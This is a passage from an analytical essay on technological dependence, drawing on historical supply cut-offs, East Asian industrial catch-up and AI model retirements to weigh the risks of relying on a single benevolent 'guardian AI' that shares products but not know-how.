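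Countries whose pests differed more from those of the leading research countries received fewer new plant varieties and produced less. In a later version of the paper, Moscona and Sastry estimate that unsuitable technology explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in farm productivity between countries, though this estimate depends partly on their economic model.

Suppliers can do better when they design for poor countries. In the 1960s, research centres in Mexico and the Philippines bred high-yielding wheat and rice for farmers in the developing world. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimate that a ten-year delay in this Green Revolution would have cost developing countries 17 per cent of their GDP per person in 2010. The centres were close to a benevolent provider, but they shared the means of production. Farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant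 the next, and national scientists crossed the new varieties with local ones.

### Why buyers need knowledge in order to learn

Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand, adapt and eventually reproduce technology from outside. The term comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, whose *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) argues that firms learn from others largely by drawing on what they already know. A company's own research therefore produces inventions and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable to tell which new ideas matter, and so may never see a reason to resume investing.

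An older model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, published in 1966, shows what this could mean for a whole country. Suppose the world's best technology improves at a rate λ each year, and a country closes a fraction φ of its gap with the best each year. Better-educated countries have a higher φ. In the long run, the country's technology as a share of the best is

φ ÷ (φ + λ)

If the best technology improves by 2 per cent a year, a country that closes 8 per cent of the gap each year settles at 80 per cent of the best level, while one that closes only 0.5 per cent settles at 20 per cent.

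The same formula can describe how much of a guardian AI's technology people would understand, rather than how much they would use. If the guardian improved its technology by 20 per cent a year and taught people openly, so that they closed 8 per cent of the gap each year, they would end up understanding only about 29 per cent of it. If it taught them nothing and they could not learn in any other way, φ would be zero and the share they understood would shrink towards zero. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a very inventive provider would leave people behind even without keeping secrets.

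Imported technology can either strengthen or replace a country's own research. *R&D and Technology Transfer* (Hu, Jefferson and Qian, 2005) found that, among large and medium-sized Chinese manufacturers, bought technology raised productivity more in firms that also did their own research. By contrast, Basant and Fikkert (1996) found that Indian firms earned higher returns from buying technology than from doing research. Such firms have good reason to close their laboratories, even if the country would be better off with more researchers.

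According to UNCTAD, Chileans received 34.5 per cent of the patents granted in Chile in 1937 but only 5.5 per cent in 1967. This is consistent with a decline in local research, but foreign companies may have filed many more patents while Chileans invented as much as before.

These studies suggest that imports help most where firms already have people who can learn from them. They do not show that imports alone create such people, which is one reason some governments now fund national AI programmes instead of relying entirely on foreign models.

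### How South Korea and Taiwan caught up

In 1960 the average South Korean had about half the income of the average Colombian. Today the average South Korean has more than twice the income of the average Colombian, and South Korean life expectancy has risen from about 55 years to about 83. Taiwan grew similarly. Both countries started out dependent on foreign machinery and designs and on American aid. Both were dictatorships for much of this period, but they later became rich democracies with market economies. This is hard to reconcile with Dos Santos's view that dependent countries had to choose between fascism and socialism.

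Licensing foreign technology gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies a start. In 1976 a Taiwanese government laboratory bought an outdated chip-making process from the American company RCA, which also trained dozens of its engineers. People from that laboratory later helped found the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the Dutch company Philips gave TSMC money and technology in exchange for a large stake. Taiwan now dominates advanced chip-making. South Korea's Hyundai started by assembling Ford cars, then licensed engines from Mitsubishi, and in 1991 introduced an engine of its own.

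Firms also took foreign products apart, worked out how to make them and sold cheaper versions. Weak patent protection made this easier. Until 1987, South Korea did not grant patents on drugs or chemical substances themselves. India took a similar approach to medicines from the early 1970s to 2005, and its firms became major suppliers of cheap generic drugs.

Licences and copying would have achieved little without engineers. Both governments expanded technical education, and many students went to American universities. Some worked in Silicon Valley for years before returning to start companies or run laboratories. South Korea also raised its research spending from well under 1 per cent of GDP in 1970 to around 5 per cent today.

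East Asian firms also learned from their foreign customers. Michael Hobday's *Innovation in East Asia* (1995) describes electronics firms that began by assembling goods to a foreign buyer's specifications, then designed products for the buyer to sell, and eventually sold under their own names. Buyers wanted reliable goods, so they sent engineers and inspected factories, and the suppliers learned from their corrections.

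Trying to produce everything at home often worked less well. Under import substitution, governments used tariffs and quotas to protect local manufacturers from foreign competition. During the 1980s Brazil reserved most of its market for small computers for Brazilian firms. The firms improved quickly, but their computers did not catch up with the best foreign machines, and customers paid more for worse products. Prebisch had warned in 1950 that neighboring Latin American countries were setting up the same industries, in markets too small for efficient production. UNCTAD's study adds that import substitution often increased dependence on foreign machinery and materials, and that many protected factories belonged to foreign companies.

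South Korea and Taiwan also protected some industries, so free trade does not explain their success. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) argues that South Korea differed because its government demanded results, especially exports, from the companies it helped. Companies that had to satisfy foreign customers could not keep relying on tariffs to make up for poor quality.

Other developing countries also gained a great deal from foreign technology without catching up. *North-South R&D Spillovers* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 1997) found that productivity in 77 developing countries rose with research in the industrial countries they traded with. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest probably came from vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides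 and better public health, which helped even countries that could not have invented them.

The East Asian cases show that a country can import technology without staying subordinate, but not that every country can do so. South Korea and Taiwan had an unusually rich and powerful ally that wanted them to succeed and let them sell to its consumers, and few other poor countries have caught up to the same extent.

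### A supplier that charges nothing and teaches nothing

A benevolent guardian AI would remove some of these problems. If it gave its goods away, nobody would have to sell more copper each year to pay for medicine, and Prebisch and Singer's argument about prices would not apply. The guardian would also have no reason to overcharge or hide profits. But if people controlled the AI and charged for its products, the overcharging that Vaitsos found could return, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no prices elsewhere to compare. Colombia's committee could threaten to keep a provider out of the market, but that threat would have little effect on a provider that did not need the income.

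The guardian could also correct the bias that Moscona and Sastry found. Researchers neglect Indian and Brazilian pests largely because the richest customers and most of the laboratories are elsewhere, and a guardian that cared about everyone would not have that reason to neglect them. This could greatly benefit poor countries, which now often wait for technology that suits them. The guardian would still have to find out what local people wanted. If it got something wrong, they might be unable to adapt the product themselves, whereas farmers and plant breeders were able to adapt Green Revolution seed.

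However, the routes by which South Korea and Taiwan caught up would be mostly closed. Products-only release rules out licences that transfer hazardous know-how and copying that would reveal it. Students could not go abroad to learn a closed field, because no human university would teach it. Local firms might still make harmless parts for the guardian's machines and learn to manufacture more precisely. In the medicine example, they could make the pipes and casing but would learn nothing about the biology. The guardian's bargaining power would also not fade as Vaitsos described, because its customers would never finish learning.

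Some of this restriction has a precedent in nuclear technology. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons, and the United States pressed them to stop. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from used fuel. It still learned to build nuclear power stations, and in 2009 it won a contract to supply four reactors to the United Arab Emirates, although it continued to buy enriched uranium from abroad. A supplier can therefore keep a dangerous step to itself without holding back a whole country or even a whole industry. But South Korea could buy its fuel from several countries, and the science behind the forbidden step was already well known. A guardian that also had to hide the science would close off much more technology.

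The findings about absorptive capacity apply best to dependence on a single AI, because they hold whatever the supplier's motives or prices. People who stop doing research lose the ability to learn from others, whether a foreign company drives them out of business or a benevolent AI does the work better. The harm would depend on how much science the guardian closed. If it closed only a few narrow fields, people would keep many of the skills they needed to recover. If it closed most of biology and chemistry, they would start further behind than South Korea did in 1960, with nobody else to learn from.

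Millions of people who could not have made a vaccine have lived longer because of one. An advocate could reply that people therefore might not need to catch up, since a reliable guardian could do far more for them. Preston's figures support this reply only while the goods keep arriving. A country that cannot make its own vaccines can no longer protect new patients when shipments stop, as importers found when vaccine-producing countries halted exports in 2021.

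## Cases in which a vital supply was cut off

In 2021 a handful of countries made most of the world's vaccines, so a decision by one government could leave clinics on another continent without doses. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states acquire this kind of power. It argues that networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

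To cut other countries off from a network, a state needs legal authority as well as a central position. The United States and Europe could monitor SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers, and exclude a country's banks from it. American agencies could also monitor a great deal of internet traffic, but no law let them order companies to cut other countries off.

A guardian AI would be a hub for every hazardous technology. It would have a record of what each customer had ordered and could stop any delivery.

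Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a cut-off to try to end their dependence on the supplier. The cases below show how long this can take. They differ in the supplier's share of the market, how much warning it gave, the harm done, the time buyers needed to find substitutes, and what changed afterwards.

### Reactor fuel from the United States

The closest precedent for products-only release is the American trade in enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent the isotope uranium-235. Most reactors need 2 to 3 per cent and bombs need over 90 per cent, and the same enrichment technology can produce both. From the 1950s the United States therefore sold reactor fuel abroad but kept the enrichment process secret. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls this "selective secrecy". American officials expected their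 customers' dependence to help them control what other countries did with nuclear technology.

The United States also discouraged rivals in uranium enrichment. In 1955 Britain dropped talks about helping France build an enrichment plant after the United States objected. When six European countries considered a joint plant, the United States offered them plenty of cheap fuel, and the project stalled. France then built its own plant, which started up between 1964 and 1967.

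In the early 1970s the United States was still the only country selling uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale, GAO reported in 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the three American plants, had begun requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Utilities whose reactors would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. At the end of May, European utilities seemed likely to request fuel for only seven reactors, but a month later they had made 33 requests. Worldwide, existing contracts and new requests covered reactors with a capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but the plants could supply enough for 320,000 at most.

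The commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June. In August it gave firm contracts to all 15 waiting American customers and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got offers that depended on regulators approving the use of recycled plutonium as fuel. The commission then stopped accepting new long-term customers.

Because supply was scarce, officials could hand out a commercial service as a favour. If the commission had served foreign customers strictly in order, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted, and Western Europe 1 of the 33 it wanted. Officials moved five contracts from Japan to France, Germany and Spain. While other customers waited, the commission also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

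The closure does not appear to have stopped any power station. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, estimated that a country could often go several years without new enrichment before its electricity supply suffered, because utilities held large stocks and ordered fuel long before they needed it. Nixon also promised to honour the conditional contracts. Customers signed 27 of them and later gave up 25, some because they had taken over someone else's firm contract. When Canada withheld uranium from Europe and Japan in 1977 over a safeguards dispute, electricity generation again continued as normal.

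The damage to trust lasted longer. Neff and Jacoby think the American government mainly wanted to plan further ahead and hand enrichment over to private companies, but some foreign reactor makers at first suspected it of trying to push utilities to order new reactors from American companies. Around 1979, staff at the NRC reported that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might turn to European suppliers. Similar worries later led the International Atomic Energy Agency to set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

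By January 1981, two European companies, Urenco and Eurodif, had nearly a third of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel*. World capacity was about double demand, partly because utilities were building fewer reactors than they had planned. GAO found that the American plants were running at about 40 per cent of capacity. By 1990, Nuclear Engineering International reports, most utilities could buy from any of four main producers. In 2024, according to Power Magazine, reactor owners in the United States, the former monopolist, bought 81 per cent of their enrichment abroad, including 20 per cent from Russia.

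Closing the order book sped up this change but did not start it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each spent years developing centrifuges before they founded Urenco in 1970, and France had organised Eurodif by 1973. SIPRI concludes that American secrecy delayed the spread of enrichment but could not stop it.

The new suppliers gave Europe a second source of fuel, but their technology also spread to several more countries, which could use it to enrich uranium for bombs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor working on Urenco's centrifuges, took designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

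### GPS and the systems built to replace it

The American armed forces built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for their own use and added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight.

The errors did limited harm, partly because users could correct them. A ground station at a known position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard ran such stations for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government was adding. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 the military switched the errors off because many of its troops were carrying civilian receivers.

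The United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that it could have done so in a crisis, even after 2000. They argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They see a similar scramble for alternatives after the United States forced the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026.

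Fear of being cut off from GPS was probably not the only motive for building Galileo and BeiDou. European governments also wanted work for their space industries, and China wanted a navigation system for its own weapons. European governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. China began BeiDou in the 1990s, and it reached global coverage in 2020.

The engineers on these projects already knew how satellite navigation worked. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences. The United States had published the format of the civilian signal so that companies could make receivers, and Russia had its own satellites in orbit.

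The rival systems have also protected users from breakdowns. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed, because their receivers could use GPS.

### Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without that gas. *What if?* (2022), by Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues, estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Baqaee's model with Emmanuel Farhi shows why a scarce input can matter more than its price suggests. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called calculations like those in *What if?* irresponsible, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the whole economy.

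Much of the disagreement was about how easily firms and households could replace gas. A standard formula shows why this matters so much. Suppose gas makes up 1 per cent of the economy's costs and its supply falls by 30 per cent. Output, as a share of its earlier level, is then

[0.99 + 0.01 × 0.7^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ (sigma) measures how readily people can use something else instead of gas.

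| Ease of substitution (σ) | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.04 | 15% |
| 0 (no substitution at all) | 30% |

The first and last rows are the limits the formula approaches. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that substitution would be difficult but possible. Their critics often reasoned as if a factory without its usual gas would stop.

Russia reduced gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in stages from June 2022 and ended them around the start of September. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline later that month. Germany had a mild recession that winter, and its output loss was within or below the forecast range. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann report that industry cut its gas use by about a quarter while total industrial production fell much less. Some chemical companies, for example, imported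 ammonia instead of making it from gas. Two of the three had worked on the original forecast and so had an interest in showing it was right, but the figures for output and gas use do not depend on their model.

Germany also had some luck. The winter was mild, and because the cut-off came in stages, the country had a summer to fill its storage tanks. It opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December, after less than a year of planning and building. If all the gas had stopped in March, as in the forecast, the adjustment would have been harder.

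Total output also does not reflect all of the harm. Production in the most energy-intensive German industries fell by about a fifth during 2022. The Economist estimated that high energy prices caused about 68,000 extra deaths across Europe that winter. Europe replaced some of the lost gas by outbidding poorer countries for shiploads of liquefied gas, and Pakistan, which could not match the prices European buyers paid, suffered long power cuts.

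Russia also suffered heavy losses. In 2023 Gazprom, the state company that had sold the gas, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years. In December 2025 the European Union agreed to end its remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027.

### Vaccines from India

COVAX was an international programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines and shared them among countries, including many that could not afford their own. In February 2021 it expected to deliver about 337 million doses in the first half of the year. About 240 million were to come from one company, the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence.

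In late March, India's government stopped most vaccine exports with almost no notice as a huge wave of infections spread through the country. By mid-May, according to UNICEF, COVAX had delivered about 65 million doses when it should have delivered at least 170 million. UNICEF expected the shortfall to reach nearly 190 million doses in June.

India was trying to protect its own people during one of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic. A well-meaning guardian might face a similar choice if it could not make enough of a medicine for everyone.

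Other manufacturers and donated doses filled much of the gap in the second half of the year. India resumed exports to COVAX in late November, after a halt of about eight months. By then the Serum Institute was running short of new orders, and it stopped making the vaccine at the end of December.

Nobody knows how many people died because of the export ban. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if every country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its people in 2021. The ban came when substitutes were scarcest, but it was one of several reasons that countries missed the target. Rich countries had bought far more doses than they needed, and some poor countries struggled to distribute the doses they had.

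The lasting response has been weaker than it was for gas. African governments want the continent to make 60 per cent of its own vaccines by 2040, up from about 1 per cent, and donors have offered up to $1.2 billion in subsidies. The South African company Aspen obtained a licence to make and sell the Johnson & Johnson vaccine under its own brand, but by 2022 the emergency had passed and the company received no orders.

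### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and makes a similar share of the magnets. In December 2023 it banned exports of the technology for separating the metals and for making some of the magnets. It sells the products while trying to keep the know-how at home, as an AI guardian would, though China's reasons are commercial and strategic.

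In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Officials were slow to grant the licences, and in May China's magnet exports were about 74 per cent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer after the two governments negotiated, and the United States relaxed some of its restrictions on technology sales to China.

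In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to thousands of Chinese-owned companies. The April licensing rules stayed in force. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned sales to Japan's military of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some rare earths.

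Buyers had a warning in 2010, when newspapers reported that China had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. Prices soared, and Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan has since reduced China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, until May 2025.

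Most other countries did less, because mines and refineries outside China struggled to make money once prices fell again. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a large stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed a minimum price for two of its metals for ten years. It was paying for a second source that the market had failed to sustain, much as the government had done after the explosion at the rocket fuel plant in Nevada.

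### Did buyers recover because others already knew how?

| Supply | Supplier's share | Warning | Main harm | Time to find substitutes | Lasting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American enrichment, 1974 | Nearly all large-scale exports | Years before fuel was due | Lost trust, higher costs | About 8 years for large European plants | Four main producers by 1990 |
| GPS, until 2000 | Most civilian users | Openly stated policy | Less accurate positions | Years for corrections, 14 or more for rivals | Four global systems |
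| Russian gas, 2022 | 55% of German imports | Staged cuts over a summer | Mild recession, high prices, deaths | Under a year | EU phase-out of Russian gas |
| Indian vaccines, 2021 | About 70% of COVAX's early supply | Almost none | Missing doses, unknown number of deaths | Roughly half a year | New plants, few orders |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | About 90% of refining | Almost none, but a scare in 2010 | Short factory closures | Still incomplete | Subsidies and guaranteed prices |

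An optimist could argue from these cases that cut-offs are brief, hurt the supplier badly, and soon lead buyers to diversify. India's ban lasted eight months, Russia lost its best gas market, the United States lost its dominance in uranium enrichment, and no country collapsed.

The effects on suppliers varied widely, however. China won concessions in 2025. American firms' share of reactor exports outside the communist countries fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to less than half in 1974–79, but GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) could not determine how much of the industry's trouble came from the government's own restrictions. Foreign companies were also becoming more competitive. Lost sales would not deter an AI guardian that needed no income.

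A pessimist would reply that buyers recovered because somebody else already had what they needed. The recovery times fit this view well. Gas and vaccine buyers found substitutes within a year because other producers were already operating. Europeans who wanted their own enrichment and navigation systems understood the science but had to build most of the equipment, which took eight to fourteen years. Buyers of heavy rare earths have to recreate industrial skills that had mostly moved to China, and many still depend on China fifteen years after the first scare.

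The Soviet Union helped China build a uranium enrichment plant and withdrew its assistance in 1959, but China kept what Soviet engineers had already taught it. According to SIPRI, China completed the plant and used highly enriched uranium in its first bomb in 1964.

No buyer in these cases had to rediscover the underlying science after losing the supply. Under products-only release, people would have to do that before they could build the factories. The ten years allowed for this in the medicine example now look optimistic, because Galileo's engineers took longer even though they already knew how GPS worked.

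People can often replace what a product does without replacing the product. When Germany lost Russian gas, people turned down their heating, power companies burned more coal, and factories bought finished chemicals from abroad, so the country did not have to replace all of the gas. If a guardian stopped supplying a medicine, an older drug might keep some patients alive. Substitution would work best for goods that improved on something people already had, and hardly at all for a cure for a disease that had no earlier treatment.

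### Threats that worked quietly

The best-known cut-offs are those that followed a failed threat. A buyer who gives in to a threat keeps its supply, and both sides may have good reason to keep the matter quiet. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner studied American disputes over trade, labour and the environment and found that many ended after a threat, before any sanctions were imposed. Those disputes tended to produce larger concessions than the ones in which the United States imposed sanctions.

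Buyers with the most to lose are the most likely to give in to a supplier's threat and keep their supply, so a collection of famous cut-offs will make dependence look safer than it is. Suppose a supplier threatens 100 buyers. Eighty would lose 10 per cent of their income in a cut-off, so they give in. The other 20 would lose only 1 per cent, so they refuse and are cut off. A historian who studied the 20 cut-offs would find an average loss of 1 per cent, but the 100 buyers faced an average loss of 8.2 per cent.

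In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to drop its planned purchase of a French plutonium plant, and Taiwan to drop a similar option. SIPRI notes that both relied heavily on American protection and gave way, while Pakistan and Brazil resisted similar pressure over their own contracts. A list of cut-offs would leave out South Korea and Taiwan because they lost no fuel or protection, even though dependence had changed what they did.

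Counting only the interruptions exaggerates how often suppliers cut people off, because it leaves out the years when supplies kept arriving. The Soviet Union, for example, delivered gas to Western Europe through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Some famous cases may also be less clear than they seem. Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz examined Japanese import records in *Revisiting the China–Japan Rare Earths dispute of 2010* (2023) and found no consistent fall in shipments after the supposed embargo began.

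Because these cases are missing, a list of famous cut-offs probably overstates how often cut-offs happen and understates how much influence suppliers gain from being able to impose them. With a guardian, the difference could be extreme. If its customers could not survive a cut-off, they would almost always give in to whoever controlled the guardian, and deliveries might continue for centuries without an interruption to study.

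## Lock-in, outages and withdrawal in software and AI services

Most people use AI through online services that run on the suppliers' computers. A few companies can change, retire or switch off these services remotely, and a service can stop for every user at once. Customers cannot stockpile them the way a clinic can store vaccines in case the manufacturer halts exports. These services have already had planned retirements, worldwide faults and, in June 2026, a government order that took two leading models away from everyone.

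### A few companies and what connects them

Three American companies receive most of what businesses spend on access to language models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that 40 per cent went to Anthropic, 27 per cent to OpenAI and 21 per cent to Google. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and its estimate is based partly on a survey. The firm had put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent two years earlier, so a company can lose its lead quickly.

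Usage can look very different from spending. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a tool that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more often than most customers do.

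Market shares also don't show who supplies the suppliers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 companies and laboratories that provide AI models and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as investments and chip sales, from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations.

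Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. The map contains 740 companies with links involving chips and computing, but these links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally. For AI models, the 1,204 companies are equivalent to about 28 equal-sized ones.

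These are shares of reported relationships, not revenue. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show more concentration. However, starting a search with 36 named companies will make those companies look central even in an evenly balanced industry. The searches were also in English, and private deals leave no public documents.

The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth of companies has grown since late 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration. That number would fall if a few large companies were taking over. The arrival of many small companies could explain both trends.

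To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues divided the map into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. Google had the most, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic. In chips and computing, NVIDIA had 165 such partners and its nearest rival, AMD, had 48.

This method finds well-connected companies, which are not always the hardest to replace. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC came only eighth in chips and computing, with 27 partners in other clusters, although it makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips and no other company could quickly take over that work. TSMC came first on a measure of how far up the supply chain each company is.

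The map also shows how closely rivals depend on one another. Google competes with Anthropic but also invests in and supplies it, and OpenAI sells its models through Google's cloud. A customer with contracts at two AI companies may therefore have less backup than it thinks, because one fault at a shared supplier could affect both.

### Customers rarely leave

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and software over the internet, has a longer record than AI. In July 2025 an investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. At that rate, about nine in ten customers would still be with the same provider after a decade.

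A low rate of switching does not prove that customers are trapped, because satisfied customers stay too. But the authority also found obstacles that would keep unhappy customers from leaving. Each provider's services work differently, so a customer who moves has to rewrite software and retrain staff, and providers charged fees for transferring data out. In economists' models, switching costs like these let a supplier offer worse terms later.

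Many large organisations use two or more clouds, but mostly for separate tasks. A retailer might keep its website on one and its accounts on another. If the first fails, the second cannot take over the website unless the retailer has spent months preparing for it.

Customers of AI companies seem almost as reluctant to switch as cloud customers, although changing models is usually much easier. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, 11 per cent of businesses building on language models had switched companies in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI still lost half its market share in two years, but few of its existing customers had to leave for that to happen, because spending was growing fast and the new money went to its rivals.

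### What happens when a company retires a model

AI companies regularly shut down older models. A business can keep running an old program on its own computers for decades, but once an AI company retires an online model, every request to it fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how developers responded to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for recorded changes ("commits") in which programmers moved a program off a retired model. Kim collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, and 5,139 of the commits matched an official retirement. The results on timing come from the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down. Two researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged that only 62 per cent were real moves off the retired model, so Kim used their judgements to correct the estimates.

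After this correction, an estimated 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown date. Only 9 per cent of these late moves came within a week of the shutdown, and 55 per cent came within three months.

A late change does not always mean that a service was broken. The two researchers classed 40 per cent of the late moves they checked as repairs to something in use. Another 45 per cent looked planned, with no mention of breakage, perhaps because nobody was using the program. These figures suggest that about a third of all the moves were late repairs to something in use.

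Some failures were hard to notice. In about 8 per cent of the moves the researchers confirmed, the program hid the error, for instance by returning an empty result. A feature for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, though users had some chance of spotting that mistake because they could see the dog.

Developers who had longer notice generally moved earlier, as these uncorrected figures show:

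| Retired model or service | Company | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late move by 60 to 65 per cent, but this may overstate the effect of notice alone. The shortest notices all came from Anthropic and the longer ones from OpenAI, so differences between the two companies' customers could explain part of the reduction. Moving off the Assistants API, a tool for building chatbots, also required developers to rewrite their programs rather than just change a model name, which may have made them plan ahead. Six months' notice did almost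 nothing to reduce late moves among users of the GPT-4 vision preview.

A firm shutdown date also seems to affect when developers migrate. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March to June 2026, and developers moved off it at a steady 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush before the deadline. In the week after Anthropic shut down each of three models on about 60 days' notice, developers made fixes at 25 times the earlier rate.

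Of the developers who named their new model, only 8 per cent had moved to a different company, while 16 per cent had added a second company alongside the first. Most of the rest took a newer model from the company that had just retired their old one. The typical project did this because switching to the recommended successor took the least effort. Leaving was not technically difficult, since the median change added only 14 lines of code. The exception was projects that had trained a customised version of the old model, where a typical move added nearly 700 lines.

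Experience and preparation made little difference to whether projects moved on time. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73 per cent of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, although repairs came sooner in the later retirements. Projects whose code could already work with several providers needed smaller changes than other projects involving as much work, but about 70 per cent of them were also late.

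These results come from public code, and businesses may behave differently. Many projects on GitHub are hobbies, experiments or programs that nobody uses any more, with no customers to complain when they break. A bank would probably move earlier, because it has staff who read retirement notices, contracts that may guarantee support, and monitoring that raises an alarm. But it might also have dozens of systems that use the model, and regulators who want each of them tested again, so each move would cost it more. Kim could find only changes whose descriptions named the retired model, which leaves out developers who moved without saying so and those who abandoned their projects.

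A well-meaning guardian could easily give longer notice than any of these companies, and that would help when it replaced one product with another. But most of the developers Kim studied switched late, even though they nearly always had a replacement available. If the guardian announced that it would stop making the component in the medicine example, the factory's staff would have no replacement to switch to, however early they started.

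### Two faults that spread around the world

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had not caught the error, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

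CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. They were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, banks and hospitals. Crashed computers often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's chief executive said 97 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 25 July, six days after the update.

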